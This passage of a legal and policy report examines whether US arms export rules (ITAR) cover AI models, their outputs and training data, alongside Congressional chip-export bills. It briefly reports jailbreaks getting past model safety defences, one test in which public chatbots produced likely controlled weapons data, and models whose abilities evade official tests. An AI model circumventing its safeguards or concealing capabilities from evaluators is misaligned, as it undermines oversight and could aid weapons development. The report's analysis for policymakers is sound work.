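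This control also covers things that foreigners make with American help. If the Korean manufacturer built flight controllers from the Ohio company's technical data under a manufacturing agreement, it would need US approval to sell them to another country. The same principle would raise the difficult question of whether a foreign company that received a listed AI model and trained it further would need US approval to share the result.

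ITAR sets a policy of denying licences for some countries, which FindLaw's copy of the rule lists as Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. A second group, which includes Russia, faces similar policies with specified exceptions. Exemptions from the licence requirement generally do not apply to either group. A policy of denial is slightly weaker than a statutory ban because officials can make exceptions where the law permits, but an ordinary commercial exporter should expect refusal.

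The groups change with US foreign policy. Crowell & Moring report that the Department of State's November 2025 amendment to the rule lifted the embargo on Cambodia. WOKV's *US removes Syria from arms export ban as Trump administration draws closer* (2026) reports that the administration said on 30 September 2026 that it was removing Syria. China remains the most important entry for the debate about AI, because if a model were put on the Munitions List, a policy of denial would immediately apply to exporting it to China, without a new rule.

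Because ITAR counts past citizenships, the denial policy also affects people living in the United States. If the company's Brazilian engineer had been born in China and given up Chinese citizenship years ago, DDTC would probably refuse a licence to show her the code.

A foreign buyer similarly has to consider its own employees' nationalities. The Korean manufacturer might employ a Vietnamese engineer, and giving that engineer the American data could count as a transfer to Vietnam. To reduce the number of licences needed, ITAR lets foreign companies share unclassified data with regular employees of other nationalities if the companies meet security conditions, which may include questioning employees about significant contacts with countries under a policy of denial.

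| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Annual, from $3,000 | None |
| Exports to allies | Licence needed unless an exemption applies | Depends on the item and the country |
| Listed part in a foreign-made product | Remains controlled at any share of value | Usually no control up to 25 per cent US controlled content, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations |
| Transfer between foreign countries | State Department approval needed unless an exemption applies | Licence needed only if a rule requires one for the new transfer |
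| Exports to China | Policy of denial for listed items | Varies by item, user and purpose |
| Foreign employee in the United States | Every citizenship ever held, and current permanent residency | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
| Training and technical help | Approval needed for defense services | Restricted mainly for certain weapons and military-intelligence uses |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation, set in 2025 | $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value |

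The difference is smallest for military items on the Commerce list, such as many tank parts, because BIS also has a policy of denying these to China. It is greatest for ordinary commercial technology. If a general-purpose AI model were moved from the EAR to ITAR, its developer would face new requirements in countries where it now sells the model freely.

### Exemptions and encrypted transfers

ITAR has many exemptions, each with its own conditions. The Congressional Research Service lists examples such as specified unclassified hardware, some kinds of technical data, transfers by or for the US government, and certain exports to Canada. Several exemptions do not cover items on the Missile Technology Control Regime's list. An exporter that uses an exemption must keep records for five years from the transaction and is responsible for showing that it met every condition. For a few joint weapons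 programmes, including the F-35, DDTC can also replace case-by-case licences with one long-term authorisation for eligible allies.

An exemption lets universities share unclassified technical data with some foreign employees without a license. The employee must work there full time, live in the United States throughout the employment, and not be a national of a country covered by the denial rules. Graduate students often don't qualify because they aren't full-time employees, and Chinese researchers don't qualify because the denial rules cover China.

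ITAR's rule on encrypted storage would let the Ohio company keep a backup of its code in Germany without a licence. The sale would still require one, because the Korean buyer would need the decryption key.

Encryption would help an AI developer in the same limited way. If ITAR controlled the developer's model weights, the developer could keep an encrypted copy in an eligible foreign data centre. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the rule would not cover a decrypted copy that the data centre's foreign staff could access. The developer would then need another exemption or a licence before serving customers from that site.

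### The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom

The broadest recent relief from ITAR licensing comes from AUKUS, the security partnership among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Congress authorised an exemption in December 2023 but required the State Department to certify that the allies' export controls were adequate. Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* that the department had not done so by the following April. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, after the State Department (2024) issued an interim rule, and the department published a final version in December 2025.

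If the Ohio company's customer were in Britain, it might need no licence at all. eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets out the main conditions:

- The transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Each party must be an eligible US company registered with DDTC, a national government agency of one of the three countries, or an approved Australian or British organisation called an Authorized User.
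- The item must not appear on the Excluded Technology List.
- The transfer must fall below the value limits for notifying Congress and must not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

The exclusions could make the drone software ineligible for the exemption. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, a copy of the Excluded Technology List, begins with most items that carry the "MT" label for missile technology. That label can also apply to drones and their components, because a long-range drone can carry a weapon much as a cruise missile does. The company would have to check the entry for its flight controls before relying on the exemption.

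More than 700 Australian and British organisations had become Authorized Users by December 2025, according to the Department of State. That shows considerable interest but does not measure how much trade uses the exemption. The exemption covers most commercial defence trade among Australia, Britain and the United States, according to law firm commentary republished by Mondaq. It also permits classified transfers that meet its conditions, though the parties must still follow their countries' security rules.

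Commenters on the interim rule asked for more freedom outside the three countries, but the department replied that the statute did not allow it to extend the main exemption that far. It instead created a separate exemption, described by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), for certain transfers supporting the three countries' armed forces. For example, an American contractor embedded with British troops abroad may be able to give them a spare part without a new licence if the part originally left the United States with approval.

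The exemption lets many items move freely among the three countries, but sending them anywhere else still requires American permission. A British company that received the drone software without a licence would need State Department authorisation to send it to Poland. The department also confirmed that items made from technical data sent under the exemption remain subject to its rules on later transfers.

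### The planned general licence

South Korea may soon get some relief as well. *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Fleet White, the assistant secretary of state who oversees arms transfers, said the department hoped to proceed "in the next month or so" with a general licence for trusted partners. The licence would approve transfers of certain items in advance, without a separate application for each. White named South Korea as a possible beneficiary. The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) describes the plan as exempting less sensitive defence items from case-by-case control.

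The department has not yet identified the eligible countries or items. Its November statement referred to transfers to partner governments. If AI models were listed, a general licence limited to governments might let a developer supply South Korea's defence ministry but not a Korean bank or hospital.

The general licence is part of a wider effort to narrow and speed up ITAR. A 90-day review that ended on 28 October 2026 advanced 12 regulatory changes, and the department says it wants the Munitions List to focus on items that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. One proposal, published on 1 October, would move certain items to the Commerce Department's control. Crowell & Moring report that another rule, effective 19 October, narrowed the controls the department had placed on large underwater drones the year before. Adding general-purpose AI models to the list would go against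 this effort, although officials could argue that the most capable ones provide a critical advantage.

### Penalties and enforcement

A person who wilfully violates the Arms Export Control Act can face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, the same criminal maximums as under the EAR. The State Department can also impose civil penalties without proving that anyone intended to break the law. In January 2025 it set the maximum for most such violations at $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. The department can also bar offenders from ITAR exports, which may end a defence company's foreign business.

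The best-known university case, *United States v. Roth*, also involved military drones. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas that can alter the flow of air over a wing. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, unlicensed access to the project's technical data. He also travelled to China with project documents after a university export control officer warned him that the rules applied. A jury convicted him in 2008 and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

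Roth argued on appeal that the jury should have had to find that he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected this in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were listed. This standard protects researchers from criminal conviction for honest mistakes, but gives them little protection if they ignore a warning. The case also shows that sharing data inside an American laboratory can lead to prison.

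Companies more often settle civil charges. In August 2024 RTX, the aerospace company formerly called Raytheon Technologies, agreed to a $200 million penalty over 750 alleged violations. The State Department suspended half the penalty on condition that RTX spend that money on improving compliance. Employees had carried controlled items into countries covered by the denial rules, and the company had exported other items without approval because it had wrongly classified them as outside ITAR.

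AI developers would be especially likely to make classification errors of this kind if the Munitions List described models by what they can do. An engineer can measure a flight controller's abilities before selling it, but developers and users sometimes discover what an AI model can do only after its release. A developer might therefore find that it had been exporting a defense article for months, and it could face civil liability even if it had not known.

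## The view that ITAR already reaches some AI

An American company that trains an AI model to aim a listed weapon generally needs the State Department's approval to send the model abroad, as it would for the weapon's blueprints. People who say that ITAR already reaches AI usually start from this case. Some go much further and argue that the rules cover certain answers from ordinary chatbots. If they are right, AI developers may already be exporting technical data without licences, even though nobody has added their models to the Munitions List.

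### AI built for weapons

The law firm Miller Canfield explains that software can fall under ITAR in two ways. Either the Munitions List includes that kind of software, as it does military cryptographic software, or the software counts as technical data. Much military AI would be covered in the second way, because the eCFR definition of technical data includes software "directly related to defense articles".

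Suppose the company wants a program that finds tanks in the pictures from a listed imaging system. It downloads a free image-recognition model, collects 200,000 photographs, pays people to mark the tanks in them, and trains the model until it picks out tanks reliably. Its engineers then write code that passes the results to a weapon's aiming system. The company now holds a learning algorithm, a set of marked photographs, new model weights and source code, and ITAR may treat each differently.

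The algorithm is the part of an AI system least likely to need a licence. In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, examined how international control lists apply to AI. Those lists control technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms have too many uses to meet that test in most cases, and developers have usually published them anyway.

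Whether the photographs are covered may depend on what they show and how they were prepared. Pictures from news websites labelled "tank" or "no tank" would be of little help to a foreign army. But Brockmann notes that selecting and labelling data often tailors them to the developer's purpose, so a carefully prepared set may suit only one kind of system. Friling Law's 2026 guide, *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, gives stronger examples: data that reflect a listed system's performance, contain its targeting parameters or come from simulations of controlled missions. Images from the listed sensor, with the distances at which it can tell a tank from a lorry, would fit that description.

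The company could export such data before it has a working model. AI developers often employ people outside the United States to label data, according to the law firm Steptoe's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), and sending those people controlled data is an export. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of general AI models, argues that export controls should concentrate on training data because existing rules may be sufficient for the chips and software used to train AI systems, while the risks come from what the systems learn. ITAR can already do some of this for data taken from weapons, but it does little about commercial or public data, from which a military model can also learn a great deal.

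The code that connects the model to the aiming system is the clearest candidate for control. The new weights are also a strong candidate, because they hold what the model learned about recognising targets and the program cannot work without them. Friling Law is slightly more cautious, saying weights may be controlled if they reflect a controlled system's characteristics or capabilities. The EAR's distinction between source code and object code matters less here, since ITAR's definition covers directly related software without separating the two.

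The free model that the company started with stays outside ITAR, because training a copy of it for a weapon creates new weights and does not connect the original to the weapon. Brockmann adds that many arms producers collect and label their own data, which makes it easier to see that the resulting model is meant for a particular system. A general model that an arms producer buys off the shelf and uses unchanged is much harder to classify. Brockmann accepts that export controls cannot cover every widely useful model and data set without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

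Friling Law says DDTC's evaluations often depend on whether the AI is uniquely military, whether its maker optimised it for the battlefield, and how deeply it is built into a weapon. This is one firm's account, and none of the three factors appears in the definition of technical data. A developer would be unwise to rely on them alone, especially because several Munitions List entries on autonomy depend on what a system can do rather than why someone built it.

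Some AI with military uses falls under the Commerce Department instead. Friling Law's examples are programs that predict when equipment will need maintenance and programs that analyse satellite images. Steptoe adds that AI that operates certain uncrewed submersibles may fall under an entry on the Commerce Control List.

### Help for a foreign military

An AI company can also need approval for what its staff do. Suppose a foreign air force buys access to an ordinary American model and hires the developer's engineers to adapt it. Helping the air force make or use a defense article is a defense service, and the engineers would probably be doing that if they adapted the model to rank targets for a missile launcher. They would not be if they set it up to translate personnel records. Friling Law warns that advice given in video calls or at a whiteboard can be a defense service even if the engineers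 transfer no files.

ITAR may also cover lessons in military planning, though less obviously. The definition of a defense service in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) separately includes formal or informal "military training of foreign units and forces", and Stony Brook University's copy of the current rule still ends with the words "military advice". This part of the definition does not mention defense articles. An American who taught foreign officers to plan an air campaign with an ordinary chatbot might therefore need a licence for the lessons, though not for the chatbot.

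The definition of a defense service also includes giving a foreign person any controlled technical data. If a chatbot's answer to a foreign user is technical data, the company that supplied the answer may have both exported the data and provided a defense service.

### The argument that a chatbot's answer can be technical data

The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group whose president spent a decade as a State Department attorney, makes the fullest case for this view in its 2025 Just Security article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. It points out that ITAR defines technical data by what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. A detailed plan for a missile guidance system is equally useful to a foreign army whether an engineer drew it, someone photocopied it or an AI model generated it, so the institute concludes that the same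 rule applies to all three.

The wording of ITAR supports this view. According to the eCFR text, the rules on exporting technical data apply even if the exporter makes no defense articles, so an AI company would not be exempt just because it sells no weapons. Lawyers have reached similar conclusions about the Commerce rules, which define controlled "technology" in much the same way. Steptoe wrote in 2024 that a model might combine general descriptions into something detailed enough to count as technology, even if its training data contained nothing controlled. Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Commerce definition "arguably sweeps in outputs from AI models".

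The argument applies to individual answers, not to the model itself. A model would not be a defense article just because it could describe a guidance system, and helping a user in Paris with a recipe would not count as an export. The Commerce Department took a much broader approach in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department required a licence for Anthropic to export two of its models or give foreign persons access to them.

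Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on that order, explains why the difference matters under the Commerce rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. A chatbot user sees no weights or source code, so the essay calls it a stretch to say that access releases the model. The user plainly does receive the model's answers, but a regulator relying on that fact could restrict only answers that contain controlled information, and could not easily justify blocking a whole model because of answers it has not yet given.

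Even so, a company whose chatbot regularly gave technical data to foreign users might have to register with DDTC as an arms exporter, and would need licences for those answers.

### A test of models from four developers

The Law Reform Institute also tested whether public chatbots produce such information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had carried out commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC. They asked frontier models from four leading US developers about several categories of items on the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

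The testers asked only straightforward questions and did not try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more. The institute did not disclose which categories it tested, to avoid showing people where to look. That precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test or checking the expert's judgement.

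The institute describes its result as a proof of concept. The test does not show how often the models gave such answers or how many categories each one failed in. No one built the items to check whether the instructions were accurate. Their accuracy affects the legal question as well as the danger, because ITAR covers information "required" to make or use a defense article, and a design that does not work is hard to call required. DDTC has not ruled on the answers, so "likely" reflects the opinion of one well-qualified expert.

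The test therefore gives good reason to think the problem is real, but it cannot show how large it is. Developers have since released much more capable models and changed their safeguards, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

### Who exports an answer?

When an engineer emails a drawing to a foreign factory, the engineer or the employer is the exporter. The exporter is harder to identify when a user in China gets an answer from a chatbot in Texas, because the user chose the question, the model generated the answer, and nobody at the company running the chatbot read it before it was sent.

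The Law Reform Institute thinks the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that developed the model, runs it and gave the user access. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. ITAR does not expressly define the term, but the institute says the regulations imply a similar definition. The user cannot be the exporter because the user is the recipient. The company decides who may open an account, which questions the model refuses and whether to offer the service in a given country.

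A developer could object that this is not real control, because it did not choose to send a missile design to China and may have trained the model to refuse such requests. It might compare itself to a company whose word processor someone uses to write a controlled report, but the comparison is weak because the word processor's user supplies the information, while the chatbot's user receives it from the developer's servers. The institute also points out that civil liability under export law is strict, so a developer whose model was jailbroken could still be liable. Officials might be more lenient because of the developer's precautions, but the precautions alone would not make someone else the exporter.

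Who counts as the exporter depends on the facts. If an American in Ohio gets a controlled design from a chatbot and emails it to a friend in Paris, the developer has given information only to a US person, and the American is the exporter. If another company builds a product on the developer's API, both companies have some control over who uses it. The institute limits its argument to companies that run their own closed models. It leaves out open-weight models, which people can download and run at home without the developer transmitting the output.

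The location of the computers creates another difficulty. If an American developer serves European customers from a data centre in Ireland, its answer to a French user is sent from Ireland, not the United States. Steptoe noted in 2024 that BIS had given no clear guidance on when a model's output counts as US-origin. An ITAR case would raise a similar question, and the developer might argue that it had exported only the model.

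### Is a new combination of public facts still public?

Developers' best defence is probably that chatbots mostly repeat already published information. ITAR's definition of technical data excludes public-domain information and commonly taught principles, so a chatbot can explain to anyone in the world how a gyroscope works.

ITAR's definition of "public domain" is narrower than the term suggests. According to Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available*, information must be published and generally accessible through one of several listed channels. These include bookshops, open subscriptions, second-class mailing privileges, public libraries, patents and conferences in the United States that anyone may attend. The list does not include the internet, from which developers take much of their training data.

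Export Law Blog reports that DDTC once took the position that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain, because ITAR's list of public domain sources does not mention the internet. The blog calls this absurd, since the list includes public libraries and nearly all of them have internet terminals. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells the university's researchers that websites count if anyone can open them without access controls. The EAR are clearer, because their exclusion for published information expressly covers websites available to the public. A chatbot's answer drawn from a public web page could therefore fall within the EAR exclusion while its status under ITAR remains in some doubt.

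The harder problem is an answer containing information that appears nowhere else. Suppose one published paper describes a sensor, another describes a control method and a third gives the properties of a small rocket motor. A chatbot that summarises the three papers adds no new information, but one that works out unpublished settings for making the three parts function together as a guided missile does. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, make the same point about biology: a model trained only on public data can still produce combinations and insights that no single source contains.

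Steptoe was more doubtful about mere combinations of public data. It wrote in 2024 that treating a new arrangement of such data as controlled technology would seemingly take BIS well beyond its existing guidance, and that such a rule would be hard to administer. A person could in theory have assembled the same facts by hand. ITAR excludes information in the public domain, and a list of public facts contains only public information. The best counterargument is that a good arrangement may save a weapons programme months of work, which gives officials a reason to worry about such answers but does not change the exclusion.

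The argument is therefore much stronger for answers that supply a missing value, solve a design problem or correct an error than for answers that compile what others have published. Steptoe expected the question to become more important as models moved from combining existing data to producing new ideas. Models have become far better at producing new ideas since 2024, so the public domain defence probably covers fewer answers now.

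The Law Reform Institute also argues that an answer does not enter the public domain merely because anyone can use the chatbot. Each answer goes to one person, while the exclusion requires information to be generally available. This argument seems right for new information, but it would be odd to apply it to an answer that repeats a page from a library book, since the page remains public however the user obtains it.

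The developer could not use this defence if controlled technical data got into a model's training set and the model reproduced them. The output would be technical data for the same reason that the original document was. Steptoe cites research in which people got models to repeat parts of their training data word for word.

### Classifying an answer before the user sees it

If some answers need a licence, the developer has to recognise them before sending them. The Law Reform Institute says that an expert typically needs hours to decide whether information is controlled, because they have to compare technical details with the regulations and check whether the information is already public. A chatbot would have to make that decision in seconds, and may be answering a very large number of people at once.

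The developer also needs to know who is asking. In the institute's example, a Canadian in Canada might receive a piece of information without a licence, a South African in the United States might need a licence for it, and a Russian in Russia might be unable to get it at all. Most developers do not collect this information about their users. *The Fable Fiasco*, a criticism of the June 2026 order by the think tank R Street Institute, points out that Anthropic's registration form did not ask for nationality and that a user can easily fake a location with a virtual private network. Rozenshtein reports that when Commerce told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the company could not reliably identify them, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

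In the institute's view, this leaves developers with three bad choices. They could try to classify each answer, but they cannot do this reliably. They could refuse whole subjects, such as aerospace or advanced manufacturing, but this would make the models much less useful to students and ordinary businesses. Or they could carry on as before and risk breaking the law.

Part of the problem is easier under ITAR than under the EAR. Because ITAR requires a licence for nearly every foreign recipient, a developer would mainly need to know whether a user is a foreign person, and could often ignore which country the user is from. It could refuse the most sensitive questions from everybody and offer fuller answers to customers who had proved they were US persons. An American customer could still forward an answer abroad, as R Street notes of the June order, but that customer would then be responsible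 for the export.

Such a filter would have to be narrow to be tolerable, and it would sometimes fail. The institute cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70 per cent of the time. Steptoe lists other measures that developers can combine with filters, such as removing controlled material from the training data, erasing particular concepts from a trained model and monitoring users' prompts. Each reduces the number of controlled answers, but none can guarantee to prevent them all.

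Another language model could do some of the checking. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 could compare descriptions of British research projects with the United Kingdom's control list. After assessing more than 1,400 outputs, it concluded that models could help at an early stage but needed structured prompts and human oversight. Current models are much better than these two, but sorting research projects for a human reviewer is also easier than deciding instantly whether a stranger may read a particular paragraph.

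The Law Reform Institute considers perfect compliance unachievable and instead wants the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, set looser expectations for common dual-use subjects, and take account of what foreign models can already do. This policy is reasonable, but ITAR does not currently provide for it. Until DDTC adopts something like it, a developer that built a good filter could still be punished for a single failure.

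### Safety tests and DDTC's silence

People who test models for danger are the most likely to produce controlled answers deliberately. AI developers ask specialists to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it can, the test itself generates the dangerous information. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American evaluator who sends a British employee of an AI company a testing protocol that reveals how to weaponise anthrax spores. The evaluator might need a licence, because ITAR covers biological agents designed or modified for military use.

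The exemptions for Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom do not help, because they exclude controlled information on biological agents. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a first authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations within weeks. DDTC can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, which would help a company with a stable team more than one that needed a new foreign specialist at short notice.

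Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House in October 2025 for DDTC and BIS either to issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or to confirm that companies did not need them. The request shows that OpenAI took the legal risk seriously, though it does not imply that the company accepts that its chatbot's ordinary answers are exports.

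Bloomfield and colleagues recommend written guidance, guaranteed response times and a narrow ITAR exemption for approved testers, who would keep records and undergo audits. They also see some value in the present uncertainty, because a developer that may be responsible for what foreign users learn from its model has a reason to find out what information the model can produce before releasing it.

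DDTC does not appear to have issued any such guidance by early December 2026, or to have announced an enforcement case over an AI model's output. The Commerce Department has been more active on AI. Its latest major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, restricts chips and the data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's summary does not mention AI models' output.

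Defence companies that use AI tools have also had to work from the general rules. If an engineer pastes a controlled drawing into a chatbot and the provider's foreign staff can read it, the engineer may have released technical data to them. ITAR's allowance for encrypted storage would probably not apply, because an ordinary chatbot service has to decrypt the drawing to answer questions about it.

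The lack of cases is weak evidence about what the law means. DDTC may think that most chatbot answers are in the public domain, or it may not have looked. Brockmann notes that officials have difficulty seeing transfers of software and information, and often need specialised audits to prove a violation. Chatbot developers may keep records of their users' conversations that would help investigators, but investigators would first need a reason to request them.

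A developer could send DDTC a commodity jurisdiction request about one sample output. The ruling would show whether DDTC accepts that a general-purpose model's output can be technical data, but it would settle little about the next output, which might differ in every technical detail. A developer has little reason to ask, since an unfavourable ruling could leave it with a licensing duty that it has no reliable way to meet.

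## The case for listing frontier models, and whether the law allows it

If the State Department put frontier models on the Munitions List, a developer would need a licence to export the model itself, whatever its answers contained. The listing would also control the unpublished know-how behind the model. Few people have publicly proposed this, but the argument for it is stronger than that suggests, and courts might have little power to stop the department from listing the models.

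### Why a model might belong on the list

Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found ways into widely used computer systems that human researchers had overlooked for decades, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. An intelligence agency that knows of a hidden flaw in a popular email server can read other people's mail until someone finds and fixes the flaw. Agencies pay skilled people to search for such flaws, sometimes for months. A model that did this work quickly and cheaply would give its holder the kind of advantage the designation test describes, and the list already includes military code-breaking software.

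The other main worry is that models could help people design weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in Lawfare in 2025 that frontier models probably lacked the critical skills for making a biological weapon but might soon acquire them. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Weights are also very hard to get back, because a thief can run thousands of copies and pass them on, whereas a stolen missile can be fired only once. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Theft has the same result, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

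A single entry on the Munitions List would impose several restrictions at once. If the State Department listed a San Francisco company's newest model tomorrow, the company would generally need a licence to run it in its own data centre in Ireland, and another to let an Indian engineer on a temporary visa open the weights in California. The department would probably refuse a request to send the weights to Shenzhen, and a licensed customer in London would need approval to pass them to a firm in Warsaw. Under the EAR, officials would have to write rules or letters to achieve each of these results.

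In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a similarly broad restriction on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order applied to every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called that breadth unprecedented, although it is normal under ITAR.

The case for listing has weak points. A licence requirement binds the developer but does not stop a foreign spy service from stealing the model's weights. Listing might push a company to guard its weights better, since carelessness could expose it to penalties, but the government could also set security standards directly. Restricting foreign staff could be self-defeating. An article in Lawfare argues that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the American laboratories' own engineers out of their best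 models.

CEPA, a Washington research institute, objected to the June order, arguing that missiles and chemical weapons have a record of real harm and AI has no comparable one. That is a fair reason to ask the government for evidence, but a weaker argument against listing, because the designation test depends on military or intelligence advantage and does not require past harm. When the State Department added large underwater drones to the list, it relied partly on what it expected the technology to become.

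A harder problem is that the ability to find software flaws serves both attackers and defenders. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test Mythos under a project called Glasswing before releasing a version to the public. If the model were on the Munitions List, a bank in Frankfurt that wanted to use it to find its own flaws before attackers did would need a munitions licence.

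### Who has proposed it

As of early December 2026, no member of Congress, federal agency or large AI company appears to have publicly called for putting general-purpose models on the Munitions List. Supporters of strict controls have mostly proposed other measures.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the laws that the government might use to track and license advanced AI, deliberately including long shots such as copyright law and a statute on biological weapons. It ranks the EAR among the most promising options, but its summary table does not mention ITAR. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025), a law journal article by a Marine Corps lawyer, concentrates on foreign-investment review, the Export Control Reform Act and the President's emergency economic powers.

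Other proposals would regulate frontier models through new institutions or rules, without making them defense articles. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a licensing system modelled on those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, under which a developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. An article in War on the Rocks calls for Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, because the government now relies on emergency export controls and private pressure. Anthropic's chief executive also asked in June for regulation that could block unsafe releases.

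### Arms-sale procedures for AI chips

Members of Congress have gone further with the chips that train AI. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. He said it would give Congress oversight of chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). In January 2026 he called advanced AI chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and objected to Nvidia's plan to sell millions of them to Chinese companies, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

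The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as Mast introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply a procedure from arms law to exports of powerful data-centre chips, but the Commerce Department would still license them. The bill does not cover AI models. A chipmaker that wanted to sell these chips to a Chinese company would apply to Commerce. At least 30 days before approving the sale, Commerce would have to send the application to two congressional committees and certify that the buyer would not help China's military or intelligence services. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the Senate would consider under the fast-track procedure in the 1976 law on arms exports.

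The committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 2. According to Khawam (2026) in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, this version would have Congress review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and require Commerce to refuse every application to send more powerful chips to China.

Khawam's account of how Congress reviews arms sales suggests that the formal vote would matter less than it seems. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since the 1970s, but none has stopped a sale, because the President can veto them. Congress has most of its influence earlier, when the State Department confidentially tells the committees about a planned sale. If a senior member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. The chip bill copies the formal stage, but the informal stage developed from State Department practice, and Commerce would have to develop its own.

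Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a stricter system in August 2025. According to Congress.wiki, his bill would forbid almost every shipment of advanced AI chips to China unless Congress passed a resolution allowing it. Mast's bill, by contrast, would let a sale go ahead if Congress did nothing.

A bipartisan group led by Senator Jim Banks introduced a companion bill in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the certification and the 30-day wait, which it extends to 60 days in summer, but its provisions on certification do not provide for a vote to block the sale. Banks got a version into the Senate's annual defence bill in July. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the senator's announcement as republished by the Indiana broadcaster WBIW, describes an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern. According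 to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to attach the measure to the final defence bill. Congress had not passed that bill when the article appeared the next day.

These votes show that many legislators see AI hardware as a military asset. They are also evidence against listing, because legislators who compared AI chips to arms still chose to leave them under the Commerce Department's control.

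### Three possible entries

The effect of listing AI models would depend largely on how the State Department described them. The table gives three draft entries in plain language.

| Basis | Draft entry | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weights of any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | The largest general models, including harmless ones | A small model trained to imitate a large one |
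| Measured capability | Weights of any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give expert-level help in making weapons of mass destruction, in official tests | Mythos, probably, and any smaller model as capable | A model whose abilities the tests fail to reveal |
| Military purpose | Models specially designed to select targets, control weapons or plan combat | A planning model built for a foreign army | Every general-purpose model |

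The compute entry would be the easiest to apply. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the number of training operations as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights would need about 9 × 10^25 operations if trained on 30 trillion tokens, which would fall outside the entry, and 1.2 × 10^26 if trained on 40 trillion, which would fall under it. A developer could calculate this before training and warn its foreign engineers.

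But compute measures how much work went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. If a better training method halved the number of operations needed, an equally capable model could fall below the threshold. Companies also design products around such limits. Khawam recalls that Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below an earlier export threshold. The threshold would also need frequent revision as training runs grew and older frontier models became ordinary.

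The government has tried a compute threshold before. Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

An entry based on capability would be closer to the reason for listing models, and it would suit the rest of the Munitions List, which often describes what an item can do. But capability is hard to measure. A model with a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt will probably fail a test that allows one attempt. If it can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The entry would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the skill of the people directing it, although a foreign intelligence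 service would face none of those limits.

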